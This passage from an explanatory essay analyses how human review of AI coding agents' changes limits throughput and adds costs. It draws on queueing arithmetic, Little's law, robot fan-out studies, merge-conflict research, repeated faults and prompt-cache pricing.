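Another objection is that review is often a small part of the time between a request for software and its delivery to users. GitLab (2026), which sells software for managing development from planning to release, says large enterprises take well over 200 days to deliver software, with active development taking only 10% to 20% of that time. In its invented example, a 281-day delivery cycle includes about 32 days of coding. Halving the coding time would save 16 days, or 6%, and eliminating it would still leave about 88% of the cycle. The rest of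 the cycle goes to waiting for clarifications, test environments, approvals and other teams.

GitLab uses the example to show that faster coding achieves little, but the same calculation applies to faster review. Chen and Stratton's average of 10.48 days from submission to merge would be less than 4% of a 281-day cycle, and eliminating it would shorten the cycle to about 270 days. If the project needed ten such changes, each waiting for the one before, they would take 105 days, or 37% of the cycle, and eliminating that time would speed up delivery by a factor of about 1.6. So the number of approvals that have to happen one after another matters more than the size of the project.

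Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, denies that code review is the bottleneck for most teams. It suggests counting the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If these pile up, the bottleneck must come after review, and faster review will only add to the pile. Octopus Deploy reports that only 8% of teams release changes one at a time, while the rest release them in batches. In GitLab's survey, 85% of respondents agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, but Octopus Deploy objects that the survey didn't measure how many finished changes were waiting for release.

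The test works well for a team that produces a steady stream of unrelated changes. When changes are released in batches, review can add no delay for customers or more delay than the review itself takes, depending on when the work starts. Suppose the company with the database task releases software every Friday, and all five steps go live together. If the agent starts at 9:00 on Monday, the unreviewed version is ready that afternoon and the reviewed one on Wednesday afternoon, but customers get either version on Friday. If the agent starts at 9:00 on Thursday, the unreviewed version is ready that afternoon and goes out on Friday, but the reviewed version isn't ready until the following Monday, so customers wait an extra week.

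The second step of the database task needs the first step to be approved, but may not need it to be released. The agent can therefore be waiting for a reviewer while dozens of approved changes from other projects wait for Friday's release, so a backlog of approved changes doesn't prove that the agent can continue.

Octopus Deploy's own list of likelier bottlenecks includes manual verification and meetings of change approval boards, which decide whether a change may go live. GitLab's list also includes approvals. When the change comes from an agent, these are also human reviews, done later and by different people. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that code review is the longest wait than against the claim that human approvals are.

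Each company sells tools for the stages it describes as slow, so both have an interest in the answer. GitLab recommends following one small change from request to production and writing down every wait and handoff, which is a way to check without relying on either company's claims.

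## When many agents work in parallel

The five steps of the database task had to happen in order, so every wait for a reviewer held up the whole job. If the company instead gives its agents a list of 200 unrelated bugs, an agent waiting for a review of one repair can start on the next bug immediately. The review still delays that repair by three and a half hours.

The number of finished repairs then depends on how much the agents can produce and how much the reviewers can check. Throughput, the number of finished, reviewed changes per day, is the smaller of the two:

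throughput = the smaller of (changes produced per day) and (reviewer hours per day ÷ active review time per change)

The invented team's 12 reviewer hours are enough to check 24 changes a day, the number three agents produce in eight hours.

| Case | Changes produced per day | Changes the team can review | Throughput | Added to the backlog per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 16 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
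| Three agents | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Six agents | 48 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Three agents, each twice as fast | 48 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Six agents, 15-minute reviews | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Six agents, 24 reviewer hours | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

After a five-day week with six agents, 120 changes are waiting for review. Reviewing them will take 60 hours, which is all the review time the team has the following week. The company has paid for the computing that produced the changes but has not yet benefited from them.

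The formula doesn't include the three-hour wait. If better notifications cut it to ten minutes, the team would still finish 24 changes a day. If each review took an hour instead of half an hour, the team would finish 12.

### Little's law

A longer wait does raise the number of changes that are waiting at any moment. The relationship is called Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, who proved it in 1961:

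changes waiting = arrival rate × waiting time

The invented team's normal load is 21.6 changes a day, or 2.7 an hour. With its three-hour wait, the law gives an average of 2.7 × 3, or about eight, changes waiting. Together, a day's changes wait 21.6 × 3 = 64.8 hours, which over an eight-hour day also works out to about eight changes waiting at a time. The law holds whatever order reviewers take the changes in, and whether changes arrive evenly or in bursts, as long as about as many leave the queue as enter it over the period in question.

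If the wait grew to 30 working hours while the reviewers kept up, 81 changes would be waiting instead of eight, but the team would still finish 21.6 a day, or 5,400 over a year of 250 working days. With the three-hour wait, about nine changes are still in the queue or under review when the year ends, which reduces the year's output by less than 0.2%. With the 30-hour wait, 82 changes are unfinished, which reduces it by 1.5%. The company loses that output only once, when it starts using review.

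A team can also use the law to estimate its average wait without timestamps. If 40 changes are waiting and reviewers finish ten a day, the average wait is about four days.

If each agent can't start other work until a reviewer approves its change, each change occupies an agent for four and a half hours. By the same arithmetic, a steady 2.7 changes an hour keeps 2.7 × 4.5, or about 12, agents occupied instead of three. The nine extra agents cost the company very little, because a stopped agent is little more than a saved record of its task. Nine extra employees who spent most of the day waiting would cost a great deal, which is one reason slow reviews worried companies more when people wrote all the code.

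### How many machines one person can run

Robot researchers worked on a similar limit in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to supervise several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as an estimate of the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on the interaction effort, which is roughly the time the operator spends on the robot whenever it needs attention:

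fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. An agent that works alone for an hour and then needs a half-hour review has a fan-out of (60 + 30) ÷ 30, or three. While the reviewer checks one agent's change, the other two are working.

That calculation assumes that an agent stops while someone reviews its change. If the agent starts the next task straight away, it produces a change every hour. A person who reviews all day finishes two changes an hour in either case, so they can keep up with only two agents that never stop. The invented team's 12 reviewer hours equal one and a half people reviewing all day, who can keep up with three such agents.

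If a better agent writes the same change in six minutes and the review still takes half an hour, the fan-out falls to (6 + 30) ÷ 30, or 1.2. A reviewer who could run three slow agents can run only about one fast agent, and still finishes two changes an hour.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the effect of speed with simulated robots searching a maze. Students sent the robots toward goals by dragging markers on a screen. Some early participants made little effort, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. For robots that could bounce off obstacles but couldn't plan a route, raising the speed from 3 to 15 cut the average number a person kept moving from 4.44 to 1.62. The robots were five times as fast but together covered only about 1.8 times as much ground, calculated as speed multiplied by the number of moving robots.

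A high fan-out is therefore not worth pursuing for its own sake. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, which doesn't help with a task that depends on speed.

Making the robots more capable helped more. In the races at a single speed, participants kept an average of 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles. The estimated effort per interaction was about the same for both. Similarly, a coding agent that took on a four-hour job whose review still took half an hour would have a fan-out of nine.

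The comparison with robots probably makes this look easier than it is. The operator of a search robot only decides where it should go next, but a reviewer has to check what the agent has done. A four-hour job usually leaves more to check than a one-hour job, and if review time grows in proportion to job length, the fan-out stays at three.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing them until they stopped. They found that in practice people stepped in sooner, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around it. Similarly, a developer who keeps checking on an agent that could have finished alone can run fewer agents at once.

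### Adding the wait to the formula

Operators can also be slow to respond. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the original formula sets the limit too high for drones because it assumes that the operator attends to each one immediately. They add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

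A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Only three people tried each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

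The smallest drop, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The worst results came with software that suggested ways to avoid busy periods later in the mission. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed drones that needed immediate help.

With the invented team's figures, the modified formula gives 60 ÷ (30 + 180) + 1, or about 1.3 agents per reviewer, instead of three. But the wait drops out of the formula, and capacity returns to three, because a change in a queue takes none of the reviewer's time and the agent that wrote it is already working on something else. Counting the wait would make sense if a waiting agent were like a drone circling over enemy territory, where each minute of waiting does harm.

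The finding about overlooked problems still matters for agents that need help mid-task. A developer may not notice that an agent has stopped to ask a question if its window is behind seven others. The delay matters little if many other agents are producing finished work, but more if the stalled task is urgent.

### More code and only a few more releases

If people's time limits throughput, agents should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because once agents became common, many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately.

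They studied autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that a developer supervises live, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Adopting all three raised commits by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions of the software) by 30%. The table gives the separate effect of each tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. It also includes a prediction for autocomplete, calculated here from the rounded parameters of the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their results.

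| Outcome | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents supervised live | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | not estimated |

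The model treats software production as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. When a person has to check an agent's code, the model counts either the amount the agent produces or the amount the person has time to review, whichever is smaller. The throughput formula has the same limit. If agents produce 48 changes and 12 hours of review cover 24 of them, the model counts only those 24.

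How much of a gain at one stage reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra bicycle frames without extra wheels produce no more bicycles. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and human effort, which means that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a company minimizing its costs would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of human effort.

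If code output rises by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by this factor:

gain = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The 0.75 is the estimated share of a small gain that passes to the next stage, so 1% more code produces about 0.75% more output there. Doubling the code (A = 2) raises the next stage's output by about 43%. Increasing it tenfold raises that output by about 59%, which is also about the most that any amount of code can add. The formula applies again at each later stage, so the gain keeps shrinking before release.

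The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the measured effects. Demirer and colleagues call it suggestive, and it assumes that the elasticity is the same at every stage. They fitted the model only to autocomplete, which affects just the writing of code, because agents also create files, commits and pull requests. Unlike agents, autocomplete can't work on several tasks while a developer reviews another. When they applied the fitted model to agents, the actual gains in pull requests were well above its predictions.

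A bigger gap for parallel agents is that the 30% release figure covers only autocomplete and agents that a developer supervises live. Demirer and colleagues don't report a release effect for agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release themselves. Among the live agents, the gain came mainly from users of Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's live agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

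The results also don't isolate the effect of review. For live agents, much of the gain in lines of code disappears when output is counted in files, before a colleague sees anything, possibly in part because agents write longer code for the same job. Besides review, the later stages include testing, deciding what to build and preparing a release, all of which take people's time. Counting releases also understates the gain if each release now contains more changes.

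The results fit a shortage of human hours better than they fit delay. By Little's law, a longer but steady wait postpones output once and then leaves the rate unchanged. Even a two-week wait would have stopped affecting the rate of output by the time Demirer and colleagues measured the effects, about five to seven months after adoption. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests companies move people and resources to the late stages, such as merging and releasing, which also fits a shortage of human hours.

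The prediction would also change if people moved between stages, because the model's formula holds their effort fixed. In the model from METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, researchers can spend less time coding once agents speed it up. If they produce eight times as much code, their overall gain in that model is about 2.8 times, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, makes little difference. Similarly, if agents took over the invented team's coding and each of the four developers reviewed for six hours a day instead of three, the team could check 48 changes a day, enough for six agents.

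### Agent hours and human hours at OpenAI

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people there worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, agents supplied 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

That is 24.8 agent hours per human workday. At the invented team's pace of half an hour of review for every hour of agent work, the researchers would have to spend 12.4 hours reviewing in an eight-hour day. Even if they did nothing but review, they could spend at most 19 minutes on each agent hour. Either they check much more lightly than the invented team, or the agents spend much of their time on work that no person reviews. The agents probably spend some of their time that way, since OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor experiments and get technical help.

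One agent that runs day and night supplies three eight-hour workdays, so the ratio also doesn't mean that each researcher runs three agents side by side. OpenAI says that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, but it counts agents that other agents started, and those may report to another agent instead of a person.

People still intervene often on longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and where a researcher had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An intervention might be a ten-second answer or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure the labor involved. But it suggests that a researcher with several agents can't simply wait for them to finish.

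OpenAI builds and sells these agents, and it describes its measurements as preliminary. They cover most, but not all, of its researchers' agent use, and "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI also names computing power as a limit on its research. A researcher whose agents have 20 experiments ready to run may be waiting for chips, in which case more review hours wouldn't help.

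### Switching between agents

The throughput formula assumes that a review takes half an hour no matter how many agents the reviewer oversees, which is probably too optimistic. In the earlier example, the reviewer spent five minutes of the first review recovering the context. If a reviewer who moves between six unrelated projects needs 15 minutes for this, each review takes 40 minutes, and the team's capacity falls from 24 changes a day to 18.

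Olsen and Wood expected this effect. They count monitoring all the robots and recalling each one's situation as part of the interaction time, so that time should rise with the number of robots. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, the estimated effort per interaction was about 39% higher when people kept 4.44 of them moving than when they kept 1.62 moving. But for the simplest robots, the effort was lowest when people kept the most robots moving. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that an operator who can barely keep one robot going spends the time issuing commands instead of planning. Cummings and Mitchell tried to isolate the time operators took to switch between drones and couldn't, because the software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

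*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes the extra work of running several coding sessions at once. Developers have to divide the tasks, decide what information each session needs, and keep track of which tasks depend on others. After an interruption, they also have to work out where a session left off. The paper introduces a control panel meant to reduce this work. Participants reported that it was easier to recover context and that they could comfortably supervise more sessions. These are self-reports, and METR's trial showed that people's impressions of their own speed can be wrong.

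Some developers run many agents anyway, and *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes several who work on three to eight projects or agents at a time. One of them saves long jobs for times when they are distracted, and had agents reorganizing the code of four projects, for one to two hours each, while writing the quoted comment. The fan-out formula suggests that this is manageable, since one person can run four 90-minute jobs that each need half an hour of attention. Another developer runs three to eight agents in a grid of terminal windows, mostly in the same folder. They tried separate working copies and pull requests but gave them up because the simpler setup was faster, which also removed the point at which a colleague would normally review the code. These developers chose to write about how they work, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most.

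### When delay stops mattering

For a company with parallel agents, the latency cost falls to roughly zero only if the tasks are independent, so that no agent needs an answer from one review before it can start something else. The list of bugs meets this condition, but the database task doesn't. A company can also run out of independent tasks as it adds agents. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where there wasn't enough unexplored ground to keep many of them busy, so the researchers spread them around the edges. Twenty agents working on the same few files would have a similar problem, because each merged change could force the others to redo part of their work.

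Review latency still matters when someone needs a particular change by a particular time. Throughput measures only how many changes a team finishes, so a team that finishes 24 a day may still have a checkout page repair that has been in the queue since yesterday. A company can reduce this problem by reviewing urgent changes first, but the other changes then wait longer.

Finally, the queue has to be stable, meaning that over time changes arrive no faster than reviewers can check them. With 21.6 changes a day and capacity for 24, the average wait levels off, though it gets longer as arrivals approach capacity. With six agents, the wait keeps growing because the team is 12 reviewer hours short every day, and each day's changes wait a full day longer than the previous day's.

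## Costs of delay that remain in parallel work

Even when the invented company's agents always have another bug to fix and the reviewers keep up, every finished change spends three and a half hours in review. Meanwhile, other work may depend on the change, or colleagues may merge code that conflicts with it. These problems create extra work, so part of the cost of the delay appears later as reviewer hours or computing bills.

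### Building on unapproved work

In the database task, the agent waited for each approval before starting the next step, and the five steps took 22.5 hours. It could instead request a review of the table design and immediately start writing the copying program. Computer processors similarly use speculative execution, starting on instructions they will probably need and discarding the results if they turn out not to need them.

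With the same timings, the agent finishes a step every hour, and each approval arrives three and a half hours later. The last approval comes after 8.5 hours, so the company gets its new database 14 hours sooner. The reviewer still works for 2.5 hours. The agent can work ahead of approval only when it can throw the work away. It can write the command that deletes the old tables, but it can't safely run the command until someone has approved everything before it.

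If the reviewer rejects the table design, the agent loses what it has built on top. A simple estimate of the loss is:

expected waste = chance of rejection × work done meanwhile

By the time reviewers decide on the design, the agent has been building on it for 3.5 hours. If they reject one design in five, the expected waste is 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7 agent hours. If six agents were building on the same design, the expected waste would be 4.2 agent hours.

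An hour of agent work is cheap compared with an hour of reviewer time. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, at its "High" effort setting, cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether code is good enough to merge into a real project. If an hour of work by the agent in this invented example costs $7, the expected waste is about $5. Building ahead is worthwhile if it delivers the database one hour sooner on average and an hour of delay costs more than $5.

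Rejection rates vary widely between agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that developers merged 81.6% of the fixes from OpenAI's Codex, but only 42.9% of Devin's and 42.4% of Copilot's. If every unmerged fix counts as a rejection, the rejection rate is about 18% for Codex and 58% for Copilot. These rates overstate rejections because some of the unmerged fixes were still open. But they also leave out fixes that reviewers sent back before merging, which can also invalidate later steps that depend on them.

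The risk grows with each unapproved step the agent builds on. When the agent starts the fifth step, after four hours, none of the first four has a verdict. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that reviewers accept all four is 0.816⁴, or 44%, at Codex's acceptance rate and 3% at Copilot's. An agent whose work reviewers often reject therefore gains little from building four steps ahead, though building one step ahead may still be worthwhile.

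The formula overestimates the waste when the reviewer's objection is small, such as a request to rename a column, because the agent can adjust the copying program in minutes. It underestimates the waste when reviewers read steps out of order, because someone who reviews the fourth step before anyone has judged the first may spend half an hour on code that the agent then discards. That half hour costs $50, as much as seven hours of the agent's work.

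### Changes that go stale

An agent edits its own copy of the shared code. While its change waits for review, other changes merge into the shared code. Git, the tool most teams use to combine changes, compares the two versions with their latest common ancestor. If both have altered the same lines, or one has deleted a file that the other edited, Git reports a merge conflict, which a person or an agent has to resolve.

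A change can develop a conflict without anyone editing it. *Extending the team with a project-specific bot* (2021) describes a bot that labeled conflicting pull requests. The bot missed some conflicts that arose when the shared code changed after a pull request's last update, so the team added a check that ran every time the shared code changed. Later, the team also had the bot warn about pull requests that had been in conflict for more than 30 days and close them if the conflict remained after another 30 days.

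The chance of a conflict depends on how many other changes merge between the time the agent copies the code and the time its own change merges. If n changes merge in between, and each has a chance q of conflicting with it, then:

chance of a conflict = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the invented team, the agent takes an hour to write a change and the review takes three and a half, so about 12 other changes merge during those four and a half hours. If q is 1% (also invented), the chance of a conflict is 11%. It would be about 3% without review and 57% with the 30-hour wait from the earlier example.

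Suppose the reviewer discovers the conflict when trying to merge, the agent resolves it, and the reviewer spends ten minutes checking the result. Conflicts then take about 25 minutes of reviewer time a day with the three-hour wait and about two hours with the 30-hour wait, so the longer wait adds roughly 100 minutes of labor a day. The team can avoid most of this if the agent updates its change just before the reviewer opens it, because the reviewer then reads only the final version.

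### How often agents' changes conflict

No published study seems to measure how merge conflicts increase with the age of agent-written pull requests. The closest is *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which simulated merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests that were open or had closed without merging. It tested the open ones against the current shared code and the closed ones against the code at the time of closing. Git reported conflicts in 27.67% of the simulated merges.

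Ogenrwot and Businge break the conflict rate down by size and agent, but not by age, though their dataset includes timestamps. About 10% of pull requests conflicted in the group with a median of two changed lines. The rate was nearly 30% at 25 lines and leveled off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized pull requests. Some of this increase may be an effect of age, since reviewers tend to put off long changes.

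The 27.67% conflict rate doesn't apply to agents' work in general because the dataset leaves out merged pull requests. Developers resolve any conflicts before merging, and Git keeps no record of them. Unwanted pull requests may also have developed conflicts because everyone ignored them. Codex had the highest rate, about 32%, compared with about 15% for Copilot, even though Codex's fixes merged faster. The Codex pull requests left in the dataset may be the neglected ones.

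Agents that work in parallel can make conflicting changes even when reviews are quick. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same project. They then tried to merge the two pull requests in one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent, such as Codex, and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different agents, so the 19.8% rate is more typical.

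In about 42% of the conflicts, one pull request had deleted a file that the other changed, or both had created the same file with different contents. Two agents that create the same file may have been working on the same task, which suggests that the cause was badly divided work rather than slow review.

If q is 19.8%, the invented team's 12 merged changes have a 93% chance of a conflict, far above anything Ogenrwot and Businge found. The formula treats every pair of changes as equally likely to conflict, but in practice conflicts probably cluster in a few projects, and in a few files that many changes touch.

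*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested the extreme case in scripted scenarios, with up to 32 agents rewriting the same file at once. Only the first change could merge cleanly, so n agents produced n − 1 conflicts. Software that warned agents about overlapping edits didn't help because the warnings came after the edits. Software that planned the tasks in advance prevented every conflict. But if planning means that agents take turns on the file, each may have to wait for the previous change to pass review, as in the database task. Agents with unrelated tasks succeeded without any coordination.

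### Conflicts that Git can't detect

Two changes that each work alone can also merge without conflicts and still break the program. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one agent makes a function require an additional input while another adds code that calls the function without it.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reproduces this with tasks built around 12 helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites. The changes interfered with each other in 97% of cases. When an agent received an ideal message about the other change, 82% of the failures disappeared. The tasks were designed to cause interference, so these rates don't show how often interference happens in practice. The paper's sample of real pull requests suggests that few such problems remain after review.

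Reviewers can look for hidden clashes by testing waiting changes together, but n changes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By Little's law, the invented team has about eight changes waiting, which form 28 pairs. With the 30-hour wait, which is ten times as long, it has 81 changes waiting, which form 3,240 pairs, more than 100 times as many to test. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) proposes using the history of the agents' branches to decide which tests to run first.

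Merge conflicts seem to add work more often than they cause a change to be abandoned or rejected. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) attributes only 0.96% of the barriers in stalled open-source pull requests to conflicts and other merge problems. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study in which conflicts accounted for just over 1% of rejections of agent-written pull requests.

Many agent-written changes also merge too quickly to go stale. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent-written pull requests in a curated set from GitHub merged within six minutes. Among those that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. Staleness is probably a bigger problem at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, where the average change took more than ten days to merge.

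### One fault in many changes

Agents that share a model and instructions can repeat the same mistake. Suppose the company's instructions name an outdated date-handling library. An agent uses the library in a change at 10:00, and a reviewer opens that change at 13:00. In those three hours, the agents submit about eight more changes (2.7 an hour), which may all have the same fault.

If four reviewers work separately and nobody notices the pattern, they read all eight changes, send them back and then read the corrected versions. If the second reading takes as long as the first, the repeated fault costs four reviewer hours, or $400. That is a third of the team's supply for the day. In general:

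extra labor = arrival rate × time until someone fixes the cause × share of changes with the fault × time for the repeated review

Four hours is close to the worst case. If the second check takes ten minutes, as it did in the earlier example, the total is 80 minutes. If the first reviewer warns the others before they open the remaining changes, they can send those changes back unread. The fault then costs about $56 for eight agent revisions, even if each takes an hour.

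The number of affected changes grows with the wait. With the 30-hour wait, agents submit 81 more changes before a reviewer opens the first one, and reading them a second time would take about 40 hours, more than three days of the team's review time. If reviewers could open every change immediately and finish it in half an hour, only one or two more would arrive before the first verdict. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of affected changes at any wait.

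When a reviewer rejects a change for using the old date library, the agent corrects that change, but the other agents keep using the old library until someone edits the instructions. If the reviewer only comments "use the new date library" on the pull request, the relevant delay is the time it takes someone to notice that the same comment keeps coming up.

Agents can repeat a fault even across independent tasks, because the fault comes from the agents or their instructions, not from the bugs they are fixing. No published measurement of how often this happens seems to exist. Xu and colleagues found that 99.5% of overlapping pairs came from the same agent, so the conditions for it are common, but two changes by Codex can have entirely different faults.

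### Restarting a paused agent

When an agent continues a task, the model has to process everything the agent has read and done so far. Providers keep the results in a prompt cache for a while, so the next request can reuse them at a large discount. If the reviewer answers after the cache expires, the company pays to process the whole history again.

These are the costs of resuming a session with 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) of history, about 75,000 words:

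| Model | Shortest cache lifetime | Resuming before expiry | Resuming after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 minutes | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 minutes | $0.02 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 minutes | $0.01 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 minutes | $0.04 | $1.00 |

The Fable and Opus prices come from Franzen. The Sonnet prices combine Anthropic's *Pricing* with *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), in which Anthropic halved the price of reading Sonnet's cache. The Astra prices come from Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, and the 30-minute lifetime comes from OpenAI.

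All four caches expire during a three-hour wait. If the agent does the database task on Fable 5.2 and has 100,000 tokens of history at each restart, its four restarts cost $4, compared with $250 for the reviewer's time. The restart cost stops growing once the cache expires, so resuming after a weekend costs the same as resuming after ten minutes. If a reviewer approves an independent change on the first reading, the agent doesn't need to resume.

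Companies can keep a cache alive by resending the history at intervals. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, calculates the longest pause for which this is cheaper than letting the cache expire:

longest pause = interval × (price of rewriting the cache ÷ price of reading it − 1)

At the Anthropic prices that Khailo used, with a request every four minutes, the break-even point between keeping the cache alive and letting it expire was 46 minutes. At Fable 5.2's prices, the ratio in the formula is 50 and the break-even point is 196 minutes. The invented team's review takes three and a half hours, slightly longer than that, so keeping the cache alive would cost about $1.07, seven cents more than letting it expire. For Opus 5.5, the break-even point is 96 minutes.

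OpenAI also offers a cache that lasts at least 12 hours, but writing it costs twice as much as writing the ordinary cache. With 100,000 tokens on Astra, writing the 12-hour cache and reading it once costs $2.04, while writing the ordinary cache twice costs $2.00. The 12-hour cache is cheaper only if the agent resumes from it at least twice.

Idle agents may cost nothing. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to run a session on its hosted agent service, but doesn't charge for time spent waiting for a message or a confirmation. A company that runs models on its own machines has to decide what to do with a waiting agent's stored history, which takes up memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

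Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, measured this tradeoff with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, on four GPUs. Keeping the history of 72 paused agents in GPU memory cut the rate at which the machine completed other requests by 41%. When the system dropped the history instead, a resumed agent took about 0.7 seconds to start answering rather than 0.07, a difference hardly noticeable after a half-hour wait. Choi and Joshi found that moving the history to the machine's ordinary memory was worthwhile for pauses longer than about a second.

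Ordinary memory can fill up too. By Little's law, doubling the wait halves the number of agents that can pause each hour before the same memory is full. Choi and Joshi simulated twice the load at which memory fills. Their method of choosing which histories to keep let the machine complete 23% to 51% more requests than two standard setups. Their waiting times were synthetic, and they had no data on how often real systems reach such loads.

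The time a requester spends remembering a task probably costs more than rebuilding the machine's cache. Suppose someone assigns a task at 9:00, and at 13:30 the reviewer asks why the agent changed how the program rounds taxes. The requester has assigned five other tasks since then and needs ten minutes to find the original complaint and remember what they wanted. At $100 an hour, that costs about $17, compared with at most $1 to rebuild the cache. This can also happen with independent tasks whenever a reviewer has a question. Remembering probably takes longer after a longer wait and with more agents to keep track of, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer for coding agents.

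### Results that lose value while they wait

Some results, such as security fixes, become less useful while they wait for review, even if the agents complete other tasks in the meantime. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per hour of exploiting a security hole, and an attack would cost the company $200,000, each hour of waiting has an expected cost of $200. The three-and-a-half-hour review then costs $700 in delay and $50 in labor. On a public project, the pull request may also show attackers where the hole is.

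Other results keep their full value until a deadline and then lose it. For these, the expected loss is:

expected loss = chance of missing the deadline × value of being on time

Suppose a customer asks to change an order that ships at 15:00, and an agent prepares the change and a reply by 10:00. With the timings from the earlier example, a reviewer who approves both on first reading finishes at 13:30, in time for the shipment. If the reviewer asks for a correction instead, they approve the second version at 15:55, after the order has shipped. The 40 minutes of review, worth about $67, went into a reply the customer can no longer use.

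Average waiting times are a poor guide to whether urgent fixes will meet their deadlines, because that depends on how many reviews take too long. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, half of the merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took longer than 2.2 hours. At that pace, a fix with a two-hour deadline would have missed it more often than not. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, the merge times of Codex's fixes fell within a narrow range, while Copilot's and Devin's fixes had many more long delays.

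Extra agents don't make a particular fix lose value any faster, but they can lengthen the queue ahead of it. Making tasks independent doesn't slow that loss, because customers and attackers act on their own schedules.

### How each cost grows

The entries for independent tasks describe tasks that don't need each other's results. Such tasks may still touch the same files.

| Cost | Grows with the wait | Grows with the number of agents | With independent tasks | What the company pays |
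|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked steps | yes | no, unless the queue lengthens | disappears | later delivery |
| Lost work on an unapproved change | yes, until the agent runs out of steps to build | yes, if several build on the same change | disappears | agent time, and reviewer hours if people read ahead |
| Stale changes | yes | yes, because more changes merge during the wait | disappears only if the changes don't affect the same code | agent time and reviewer hours |
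| Repeated faults | yes | yes | remains | reviewer hours and agent time |
| Expired caches | only until the cache expires | yes, with each agent that resumes | disappears unless the agent has to revise | about $0.25 to $1 per restart with 100,000 tokens |
| Idle machines | yes, if the company reserves memory or servers | yes | remains if agents stay paused during review | nothing on some hosted services, otherwise computing capacity |
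| A requester who has forgotten the task | probably | probably | remains when the reviewer has a question | the requester's hours |
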